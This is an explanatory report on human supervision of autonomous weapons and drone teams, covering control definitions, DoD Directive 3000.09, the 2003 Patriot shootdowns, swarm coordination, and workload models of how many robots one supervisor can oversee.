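# Human supervision of teams of military robots: interface design, intervention and law

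## What must a person know and be able to do to supervise one autonomous weapon?

Military robots are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that carry no crew. People supervise them remotely, watching them work and redirecting or stopping them when something goes wrong. In the early years of armed drones, a single aircraft needed a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls, with analysts supporting them. Software has since taken over much of the flying and some of the search for targets, and armed forces now plan for one person or a small staff to direct many air, ground and sea robots on one mission.

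How far that can go depends on what a supervisor has to do with only one weapon to watch, which is already hard.

### In the loop and on the loop

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. (An engagement is one application of force against one target.) This definition follows *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons. It depends on what the machine does, so even old and simple machines can qualify. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars by the early 1990s, arguably does, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. British doctrine for a time reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's intent. No existing weapon can do that, so the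 British definition excluded the weapons that people were worried about.

With a person "in the loop", the weapon finds and tracks a target but fires only if the person approves that engagement. With a person "on the loop", the weapon fires by itself unless the person watching it vetoes the engagement. If the supervisor is distracted or loses the radio link, an in-the-loop weapon therefore holds its fire, while an on-the-loop weapon shoots. Neither default is safe in every situation. If an air-defence battery holds its fire against a real missile, the people it protects may be killed.

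The Pentagon's terms correspond only roughly to "in the loop" and "on the loop". Just Security matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's directive and "on the loop" to its "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. But a semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has picked, such as a particular formation of tanks, so one human choice can cover several engagements. Requiring approval before each engagement would be stricter, and American policy does not require it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text does not contain it either.

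The same hardware can be used with a person in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. In practice the operator was therefore in the loop, because somebody chose to run the drone that way.

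### Situational awareness

How useful a veto is depends on how well the supervisor knows what is going on. In the 1990s, Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, gave the standard account of this knowledge, which is called situational awareness. Her model has three levels, which are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The higher levels depend on the lower ones, so a supervisor who overlooks a symbol on the screen cannot interpret it, and one who misreads it will expect the wrong thing to happen.

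An air-defence battery, for example, has a radar, missile launchers and a cabin where a few soldiers watch a display. A new track appears. At the level of perception, the supervisor sees its height, speed and heading, that it has not answered the battery's electronic request for identification, and whether the battery is set to fire by itself.

Understanding what the display shows is harder. A fast object that descends towards the battery without sending an identification signal may be a missile built to home on radars, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder approaching a nearby runway. The supervisor may not be able to tell which it is from the display, but might be able to from a flight schedule or a call to the neighbouring unit.

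The supervisor must anticipate what both the tracked object and the weapon will do. A missile will keep diving, whereas an aircraft will level out and turn. The supervisor must also know how soon the battery will launch if nobody stops it. Someone who knows exactly what is in the sky but has forgotten which mode the battery is in lacks the situational awareness needed to supervise it.

### Meaningful human control

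Most accounts of real supervision list the same few conditions. The supervisor has to know how the weapon works and where it tends to fail, know its surroundings, have time to act, and have a working means of stopping it. These conditions depend on each other, since an emergency stop is of little use to someone who doesn't know something is wrong.

Diplomats discuss these conditions as meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a weapon to answer for its use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into use in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper for delegates in Geneva by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with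 no human control at all. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not meaningfully in control. The second premise matters more, because it rules out satisfying the first by simply having a person press the button.

From this, Roff and Moyes derive four requirements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, with an interface designed for people using it in practice rather than for an ideal user in a laboratory. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Humans must act in time and be able to intervene in time, and some person must be accountable. Roff and Moyes add that what a weapon does depends on where it is used, so its predictability is never a property of the machine alone.

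They concede that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process may intervene where the weapon works faster than people can. If an automatic cut-off intervenes, people control the weapon only by having set the cut-off well beforehand. That may be good engineering, but setting a cut-off is a different job from watching a weapon and stopping it.

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini assign the human supervisor three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person keeps a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Even a weapon that errs less often than a person will make some errors that a person would have caught, because machines make different kinds of mistakes. For example, researchers have got image-recognition software to mistake a turtle for a rifle. As an "accountability attractor", the person knows and decides enough for a court to hold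 somebody responsible if the weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a decision to kill comes from a human intention.

A person can fill one of these roles without filling the others. A safety monitor who halts a malfunctioning weapon, for example, fills the fail-safe role without having thought about whether the target should die. The moral role is also the most contested. The philosopher Susanne Burri has replied that a machine following its program shows its target no more disrespect than a lion shows its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini want all three roles filled every time. They would therefore accept a mere veto only for weapons that defend against objects, such as incoming shells. For most other uses, they think a person should choose the target, with exceptions only where states have agreed on them.

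### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment.

The two phrases can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. Suppose a commander studies a stretch of sea, concludes that only enemy radars are transmitting there, and launches a drone that will search for hours and cannot be recalled. The commander has exercised judgment, but nobody has control after launch. The American phrase could permit such a weapon, whereas Article 36 asks for control "over individual attacks" and would at least want to know how long the drone could search, and over how large an area, for its mission to still count as one attack.

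American diplomats fairly object to the word "control" because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen can control every function of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. The US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. But "appropriate" has no agreed definition, which makes the standard hard to fail.

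Allies use their own wordings. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, lists "appropriate human oversight" and a reference to meaningful human control for the United Kingdom, and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO.

US lawmakers have begun to specify what human judgment over autonomous weapons requires. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require the Pentagon to field only systems that people can supervise, interrupt and switch to manual control. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. These requirements are much closer to conditions for human control, although they are still described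 as judgment.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. That was still its last update according to NOTUS's 2026 news report, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). As of early December 2026, the new version's release is unconfirmed, so this section describes the 2023 version.

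The order calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, including any change that would compress testing or curtail human judgment. According to his office's summary, one of his questions was how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops.

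Under the 2023 text, the display must be easy for trained operators to understand and should make clear which actions they perform and which the system performs. Operators must also get transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

The rules on training require the armed services to certify that operators have learned the weapon's capabilities and the tactics for its use well enough to exercise judgment. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy actions that may disrupt it.

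Limits of time and area are a design requirement. A weapon has to complete its engagements within a period and a geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for further input before it continues. This protects against a stale decision, one that was sound at launch and no longer is. (The law of armed conflict separately obliges people to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.)

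The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end engagements, even after a failure, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

The text covers well what a supervisor usually needs to know about the weapon, but covers little of what they need to know about its surroundings. The display must report on the system, but the interface rules don't require it to show who else is nearby, even though their stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* raises the related worry that software now fuses sensor data and selects targets before any drone is involved, so a person who watches only the drone may not be watching the system that chooses the targets.

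Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and target only objects, not people. The exemption makes sense because such weapons have existed for decades and nobody can select each target individually during a missile barrage. However, it also means that the weapons that give supervisors the least time to act receive the lightest review.

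The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones extensively.

### The time budget

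"Before unacceptable levels of damage occur" is a statement about time, and it is possible to write it as a sum. A supervisor who means to stop an engagement has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and get the command to the weapon. All of that has to fit into the time left before the weapon applies force:

noticing + understanding + deciding + transmitting < time available

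Suppose a battery will fire 20 seconds after a track turns suspicious unless its supervisor vetoes the launch. The supervisor takes 6 seconds to notice the track, 8 to understand it and 4 to decide, and the command takes 1 second to arrive. The veto therefore arrives at 19 seconds, one second before the launch. If the supervisor takes two more seconds to check the identification signal again, the veto arrives at 21 seconds, too late to stop the launch.

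The example also makes the arrangement look more reliable than it is, because response times vary. If they are normally distributed with an average of 19 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the supervisor meets the deadline only about 63 percent of the time. To meet it 95 percent of the time, the average would have to fall to about 15 seconds. These numbers are invented, but with real ones too, an average response time that fits the window does not show that the supervisor will reliably respond in time.

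Three of the four terms depend on the supervisor, and a faster data link shortens only the fourth. Either better displays and training must shorten the other three, or the window must grow, for example because the radar detects targets further away or the weapon waits longer before firing. The sum also leaves out cases where the supervisor cannot understand the situation however long they have, because a fact they need is not available in the cabin.

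### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

This is roughly what happened with the Patriot, an American air-defence system, in the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The criteria for that category were very broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification request, probably because of a fault on board. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired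 because they believed a missile was coming at them.

The crew were in the loop, with full authority to hold fire, and they had a minute to decide, three times the window in the worked example. But they had no quick way to find out that the software was wrong. Waiting looked suicidal to them because they thought they were the target, though it would probably have saved the Tornado, since the system would have reclassified the aircraft once its flight path changed.

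On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode this time. The crews saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false. An order went out to ready the launchers, meant as preparation and not as a decision to shoot. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired. The supervisors could still have vetoed the shot, but they had not realized that they needed to.

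Part of what went wrong is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish between acting on wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, and failing to act because the machine has not alerted the person to a problem. The second error is a particular risk with a veto, because the machine has already made its choice and the person must find a reason to overturn it.

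I would not put too much weight on the word "bias", though, if it suggests a weakness in the soldiers' heads.

The British investigators found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later judged that this largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

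With those proportions, even very good software raises many false alarms. If it mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, and every flight passed a battery, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so four alarms in five would be wrong. Not every flight passed a battery, so the true figure was surely lower. But a crew that knew the ratio would have had good reason to doubt a lone "missile" descending towards a friendly airfield. Their training had taught them little about recognising false alarms.

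John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that people need more training and expertise to supervise a system that does more by itself, because the routine cases no longer need a person and the ones that remain are those the software gets wrong. Armies tend to assume that more automation lets them use less expert supervisors.

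## What changes when several robots share one mission?

The Patriot crews supervised one weapon. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it had advanced its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles as a coordinated team. How much harder a team is to supervise than a single weapon depends partly on the number of robots and partly on how much their jobs depend on one another.

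### Separate jobs, teams and swarms

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that already carries supplies to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly by themselves, without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and steers by hand only in the final minutes. One program plans all the routes, but the jobs are largely separate, so if a drone crashes, the troops lose its load and the other drones carry on.

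In a robot team, the tasks depend on one another, so losing one robot changes what the others must do. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, compares such a team to basketball players who all know the plan and their own part in it. One of its examples is CODE, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which drones recommend joint actions for a human supervisor to approve or reject.

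A swarm is a robot team whose members coordinate largely among themselves, so that the group's behaviour arises from local rules and messages. Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consulted would call two robots a swarm, while others want at least 40. Even the 1,218 drones in Intel's light show for the 2018 Winter Olympics would not count, because an outside computer commanded each of them. Some experts find the distinction between teams and swarms unhelpful because an onlooker could not have told the difference, but it matters to a supervisor, who needs to know whether there is a plan that somebody could look up.

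### Twelve drones and a lost scout

Suppose twelve drones search a district for a truck carrying a rocket launcher. Eight are scouts with cameras, two are radio relays and two are armed. Each scout has its own sector. The supervisor is several kilometres away, and all messages to and from the drones pass through the relays. Once two scouts have identified the launcher, an armed drone engages it unless the supervisor vetoes the engagement.

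Twenty minutes into the search, Scout 3 stops transmitting. The software gives Scout 3's sector to Scout 4, which now has two to search. On the display, one symbol disappears and another changes course.

Now that Scout 4 has two sectors to cover, the supervisor first has to know how this affects the search. Until now, each scout passed over every street in its sector once every 10 minutes. Scout 4 needs at least 20 minutes to cover both sectors, so a street that the map shows as clear may not have had a drone overhead for 20 minutes. A truck can easily drive in during that time. A display that shows all eight sectors as "assigned" is correct but misleading, because it hides the longer gap between passes.

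The shared target data are a more dangerous problem. Just before it went silent, Scout 3 labelled a truck as the launcher, and the software copied the label to every other drone. Scout 4 arrives, finds a truck near the marked spot and reports a match. The display now shows two identifications, which is enough for an engagement.

When Scout 4 confirms another scout's identification of a launcher, the value of that confirmation depends on how Scout 4 reached it. If each scout mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher one time in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about the same truck only one time in 400. But if Scout 4's software starts from the label it received and finds nothing to contradict it, the chance that both are wrong stays close to one in 20. For two scouts that look separately but run the same recognition software, the chance is probably somewhere in between,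 because they are likely to mistake the same shapes for launchers.

Meanwhile, Scout 4's new route has taken it to the edge of radio range, so a relay moves north to keep the link. That leaves Scout 1 and one armed drone with a poor connection. Scout 1 had nothing to do with the loss, but its displayed position is now half a minute old. A veto may also reach the armed drone late, or not at all. The time budget for stopping a single weapon still applies, but the time needed to transmit the command now depends on where another machine has flown.

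Finally, the supervisor must anticipate the group's next step. The armed drone will set off as soon as the second identification arrives, and the software won't wait for the relay to come back.

The conditions for supervising a single weapon, such as knowing how it fails and having a veto that works, apply unchanged to each armed drone. Other demands grow with the number of robots. The supervisor must track the position, battery, sensors and radio link of each of the twelve robots, and two armed drones may have different targets at the same moment, so the supervisor must check the surroundings of both.

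When several robots share a mission, the supervisor also has to keep track of the relations among them. Twelve drones form 66 pairs (12 × 11 / 2), but most of these don't matter at any given moment. The supervisor needs to know about the few that do, such as which drone's sector a scout has taken over, which radio link depends on which relay, and which drone's identification relies on another drone's label. These relations change even when nobody touches the controls. Errors can also spread between robots, since a wrong label in shared data can reach the whole group before anyone has looked at it.

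Reassignment after a loss came up in a 2016 test, when the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones from combat aircraft. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) recounts that a few appeared to crash, and that the Pentagon office in charge said that the group could rearrange itself to maintain coverage. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the US Air Force had asked for a flight plan for each drone. The drones worked out their paths in the air, so the planners could not provide such plans and had to define a box of airspace for the group instead.

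### Four ways of coordinating a group

Who or what chose Scout 4 as the replacement depends on how the group coordinates. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways to coordinate, from the most centralised to the least.

With a central planner, all drones report to one machine, which gives each of them its task. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control. The supervisor can see the complete list of tasks in one place and, if the planner keeps a log, find out why Scout 4 got the sector. Although no person made that choice, an investigator knows which machine did. However, central planning puts a heavy load on the radio links, and the group fails if its planner fails, unless another drone can take over. The rule for choosing the new planner can be very simple, such as picking the drone with the lowest tail number.

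In a hierarchy, the supervisor's orders go to the leaders of subgroups. Suppose a western and an eastern leader each direct four scouts, a relay and an armed drone. If the western subgroup loses a scout, its leader reassigns that scout's sector and reports that the search continues. The supervisor sees two subgroups at work and may not learn that one is a scout short. A machine made each assignment, but there may be no machine that chose the search pattern for the whole district. That pattern may just be the two leaders' plans combined. If each plan assigns the road between the two areas to the other subgroup, no drone searches it.

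When drones coordinate by vote or auction, they exchange messages to decide which of them takes the empty sector. In an auction, each scout calculates a bid, for example the minutes it would need to get there plus a penalty for leaving its own work. Scout 4 bids 3, Scout 2 bids 5 and Scout 7 bids 9. Every drone applies the rule that the lowest bid wins, so all reach the same result. The supervisor can see the outcome, and also the bids if the drones transmit them. But Verbruggen (2019) points out in *The Question of Swarms Control* that while the result is still forming, people cannot readily perceive the exchanges behind it or judge how close the group is to finishing. The choice of Scout 4 followed from all the bids and a rule that engineers wrote long before, not from any single drone's decision. If a weak radio link splits the group, the two halves may hold separate auctions and award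 the same sector twice.

When coordination emerges from local rules, there may be no sectors. Each scout might keep a certain distance from its neighbours and drift towards ground that no drone has covered recently. When Scout 3 drops out, the scouts around it spread into the gap. The supervisor can watch them move, but there is no task list to display and no record of a reassignment, because no person or machine decided which drone should fill the gap. Such a group can work without sending messages, since its members can react to each other's movements, and Scharre notes that this makes it immune to direct jamming of its communications. He also concedes that specific actions would be harder to predict.

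One group can combine these methods. The scouts could divide their sectors by auction while a central planner assigns tasks to the armed drones, so that a supervisor would know where decisions about force are made.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank several designs by predictability, speed, resilience and the supervisor's influence, and none is best on all four. Simpler designs are generally more predictable, and more decentralised ones survive losses better. The rankings are based on the analysts' judgement after interviewing experts, not on trials, but the reasons behind them are sound. A group that can continue without its planner or a link to its supervisor can also continue when the supervisor wants it to stop.

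### Emergent behaviour and the limits of testing

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among the members, though nobody programmed it into any one of them. The classic example is Craig Reynolds's computer model of flocking. Each simulated bird follows three rules: avoid collisions, match its neighbours' velocity and stay close to them. The birds form a flock, although no rule describes one. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* argues from this model that whoever controls the rules for the individual can control the flock.

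That claim is fair for flocking, but less convincing for a group with several jobs in a city. Suppose engineers program every scout to approach a likely launcher for another view, and every relay to stay close to as many scouts as possible. A crane under a tarpaulin looks like a launcher. Five scouts fly to it, both relays follow them, and the other three scouts lose contact. Much of the district goes unsearched, although every drone has followed its specification. Testing each drone by itself would not have revealed the problem.

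Testing drones one at a time leaves out most of the situations a group can be in. Suppose each of 12 drones can be searching, travelling, waiting or out of contact. Testers can check every state of every drone in 48 trials, but the group can be in 4¹² combinations of those states, or nearly 16.8 million, even before counting differences in position, weather or the order in which messages arrive.

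According to Verbruggen, engineers can verify that each robot meets its specification, but this does not validate the group. Mathematical models of the whole group also often fail in practice. Messages arrive out of sync, no robot has complete information, and programmers add some randomness so that the robots don't all do the same thing at once. Hälterlein adds that even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently depending on how the swarm starts out. In 2016 the Defense Science Board judged that it would be difficult to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a military mission.

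None of this makes testing pointless. Testers can run the whole group in simulation many times. If 3,000 random runs show no dangerous behaviour, they can be about 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000. However, that figure holds only for the conditions they simulated and for the group they tested. A group of twelve that loses a scout is a group of eleven, so the tests have to include losses, broken links and false labels. (Legal reviewers face the same difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

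Some of the experts whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite consider emergent behaviour inherently unpredictable, while others think people can predict its broad pattern but not its details. Predicting the broad pattern may be enough for a search, but it usually isn't enough for the use of force, because a supervisor has to know which vehicle a drone will hit.

### Why swarms strain human control

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give two reasons why swarms complicate the debate on human control. First, diplomats have mostly pictured one operator with one weapon or a few, but directly controlling each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so humans have to control the group as a whole. Second, the robots interact with each other, and there seems to be no general method for predicting what the group will do from the rules each robot follows.

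They still argue that loss of human control is "not an inevitable consequence of swarming technology". Much depends on the design, and people make many of the important decisions before launch, when they choose objectives, study targets and set limits on time and area. This is true but somewhat optimistic, because people cannot know before launch that a bus will stop beside the target 40 minutes later.

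Verbruggen is more pessimistic because she looks at what the supervisor can do after launch. Orders can only go to a swarm's individual members, so most commands to the swarm as a whole work indirectly. For instance, a supervisor might change the spacing between drones and wait to see how the group responds. To do this well, the supervisor needs to understand the swarm's current state, which people in studies struggle to do. They tend to judge a swarm by its visible shape, which is a poor guide to its performance. There is rarely enough radio capacity for every member of a large swarm to send constant updates. Commands also take time to have an effect, and a badly timed one can make matters worse. Verbruggen concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for tasks that need constant control or urgent decisions, which include many military tasks.

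Her evidence came mostly from simulations and laboratories, and she thought operational swarms were still a few decades away. That forecast now looks wrong, because Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses drone swarm systems. But the use of swarms by armies does not show that supervisors understand what the swarms are doing, and radio capacity and human attention are still limited.

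Steering every robot by hand would not solve the problem either. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes an experiment in which simulated robots foraged for objects. Simple autonomous swarms did better than swarms whose low-level actions a person controlled, although the people adapted better to unstructured surroundings. The paper also cites a study in which people preferred highly autonomous robot teammates but knew less about the team's actions as autonomy increased. A supervisor who leaves more to the robots may therefore get better results but be less able to notice when the robots go wrong.

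### The comparison with human units

Commanders have always directed people they could not watch. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Miller, in *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, calls it the reigning doctrine of the Australian Army and consistent with American and NATO practice. Scharre gives the example of the paratroopers whom aircraft scattered over Normandy on D-Day. The drop wrecked the Allies' detailed plans, but small groups who knew the general aim fought on, and the Germans found them very hard to counter. This raises the question of whether an army could trust a swarm of robots in the same way.

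The comparison does show that a commander can have control without watching everyone. A company commander who tried to follow every soldier would command badly, and people still consider the commander in control when a sergeant chooses which soldier enters a building first.

Comparing a swarm to a unit of soldiers works less well when it comes to understanding orders. A soldier who hears "take that hill" knows what the order is for, can see when it no longer makes sense and can refuse it if it is unlawful. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, it was unreasonable in 2020 to expect a swarm to carry out such an order, and engineers had to define even a term as simple as "red thing" in advance. Software now handles language far better, which narrows that gap, but a drone still cannot be held responsible for what happened.

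Mistakes are also more uniform in a swarm. Twelve copies of one program are likely to misread a truck in the same way, whereas twelve soldiers each look for themselves and draw on different experience, so one of them may say that it looks wrong. Soldiers can share errors too, as the Patriot crews did when training taught them a misplaced trust in their system. But a wrong label in shared data spreads within seconds and looks like a fact, while soldiers can question a rumour.

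Human armies don't delegate everything, either. According to a 2017 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, mission command goes back to Prussian practice at a time when poor communications made it unrealistic to give explicit orders throughout a battle. The article describes always commanding through delegation as impractical. The RAND researchers John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, early advocates of swarming by human soldiers, also insisted that somebody must keep "topsight", a view of the whole.

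The analogy is weakest on numbers. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* (Roght, 2017), Scharre says that a fire team leader can manage three people but not 20. He argues that a person who gives tasks to robots one by one faces a similar limit, but that a person who gives one task to a whole swarm does not, so the swarm's size becomes "basically limitless". He compares such a swarm to small children playing football, who all run after the ball. He is right about giving orders, since "search this district" is no longer for 100 drones than for ten. Supervising is different, because somebody also has to notice if the drones have all gone to one part of the district and left the rest unsearched.

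Human units divide supervision among several leaders. Twelve soldiers form three fire teams of four, and each team's leader is close enough to see the other three members and is responsible for them. The squad leader deals mainly with the three team leaders. A person supervising twelve drones alone has the squad leader's job but no team leaders to help.

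## How many robots can one person supervise?

A person who supervises twelve drones without team leaders has to divide their attention among them. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* provides the standard estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. The estimate compares how long a robot works well by itself with how long a person has to spend helping it when it needs help.

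### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without human attention. Olsen and Goodrich draw a curve of the robot's performance, which falls the longer a person ignores it. Neglect time ends when performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long a person must attend to the robot to bring it back to acceptable performance. Usually little of that time is spent working the controls, because the person first has to pick a robot, understand its situation and decide what it should do.

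Suppose a drone searches acceptably for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One full cycle lasts 330 seconds, and the supervisor is busy for 30 of them, so the drone takes up one-eleventh of the supervisor's time. Eleven such drones take up all of it. This number is the fan-out. With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the general formula is:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

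While one drone flies by itself for 300 seconds, the supervisor can attend to ten others for 30 seconds each. The "+ 1" counts the first drone.

The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that their jobs are separate and that only one needs help at a time. It also assumes that the supervisor switches between robots instantly and works without a pause, which people can't keep up for long. Several studies found that performance gets much worse once a person is busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, seven drones take up 64 percent of the supervisor's time and eight take up 73 percent, so a cautious planner would stop at seven.

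A high fan-out doesn't always mean a robot is good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers can lengthen neglect time just by slowing a robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Engineers can also build a robot that works alone for hours but takes so long to instruct that the person gains nothing.

### Waiting time

So far, every robot has received help the moment it needed it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting. A robot may wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs anything. With WT for waiting time, the formula becomes:

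fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If a drone waits 20 seconds on average before each interaction, the example gives 300 / (30 + 20) + 1, or 7 drones instead of 11.

This correction is rough. When Drone 2 waits because the supervisor is helping Drone 1, the formula counts the same 30 seconds twice, once as Drone 1's interaction and once as Drone 2's wait. Waiting time also depends on the number of robots, so a wait measured with eleven drones would be too long for seven. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

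Their experiment is more informative than the formula. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Three used a table of times, three used a graphic timeline, and three used a timeline with software advice about busy periods ahead. The last three supervised aircraft that armed and fired automatically unless the supervisor vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

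Waits averaged 264 seconds when nobody had noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent. The cut was smallest in the group with the veto, but even there, where software handled most tasks, people overlooked aircraft that needed them. The group that received advice from the software struggled because they kept trying to improve the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Three people per group are too few to rank the displays, but the main finding fits the case of the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18. That crew had a veto and didn't realize they needed to use it.

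### How effort grows with numbers

Under the fan-out model, each added robot creates the same amount of extra work. Sycara and Lewis argue in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that this is only one of three possibilities.

Effort stays constant when one order serves the whole group, as when a person draws a search area on a map.

When each robot needs its own attention, the supervisor's work grows in proportion to the number of robots. Sycara and Lewis put approving targets in this category. A second person can take half of that work.

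Effort grows faster than the number of robots when a person must manage how the robots affect each other. Sycara and Lewis use the example of two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes a corner, the box turns, so the person must get the other robot to push the other corner, then return to the first. Six robots form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. If one pair in ten needs the person to intervene during a mission, doubling the team from six to twelve more than quadruples the number of interventions, from 1.5 to 6.6. Sycara and Lewis expect this sort of control to be extremely difficult even for small teams.

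A mission usually involves all of this work. In the search for the rocket launcher, one order sends out all the scouts, but each truck that might be the launcher needs its own decision, and somebody has to deal with the knock-on effects of losing Scout 3. One person can plausibly send 100 drones to search a district but may not be able to approve targets for all of them.

### A queue of decisions

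Part of the work grows in proportion to the number of robots, and these decisions queue because the supervisor handles them one at a time. Suppose each robot needs one decision every ten minutes and each decision takes the supervisor 45 seconds. Each robot then takes up 7.5 percent of the supervisor's time, so eight robots take up 60 percent and twelve take up 90 percent.

How long the robots wait depends on how the decisions bunch up. The simplest model with random arrivals is known as M/M/1. It has a single server, decisions that arrive at random moments, and service times that vary randomly around their average. If ρ is the share of time that the supervisor is busy, the average wait before the supervisor turns to a decision is:

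wait = 45 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ)

| Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 60% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 75% | 135 seconds |
| 12 | 90% | 405 seconds |
| 13 | 97.5% | 29 minutes |
| 20 | 150% | no limit |

Going from eight robots to twelve increases the supervisor's work by half but makes the robots wait six times as long for a decision. The supervisor needs spare time to clear each burst of decisions, and the four extra robots cut that time from 24 minutes an hour to six. Twenty robots need 120 decisions an hour, which is 90 minutes of work, so the queue grows for as long as the mission lasts.

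Waiting times vary widely around the average. In the same model, about 35 percent of decisions with eight robots, and about 79 percent with twelve, are still waiting after one minute, which is roughly how long the Patriot crew had before it fired on the Tornado.

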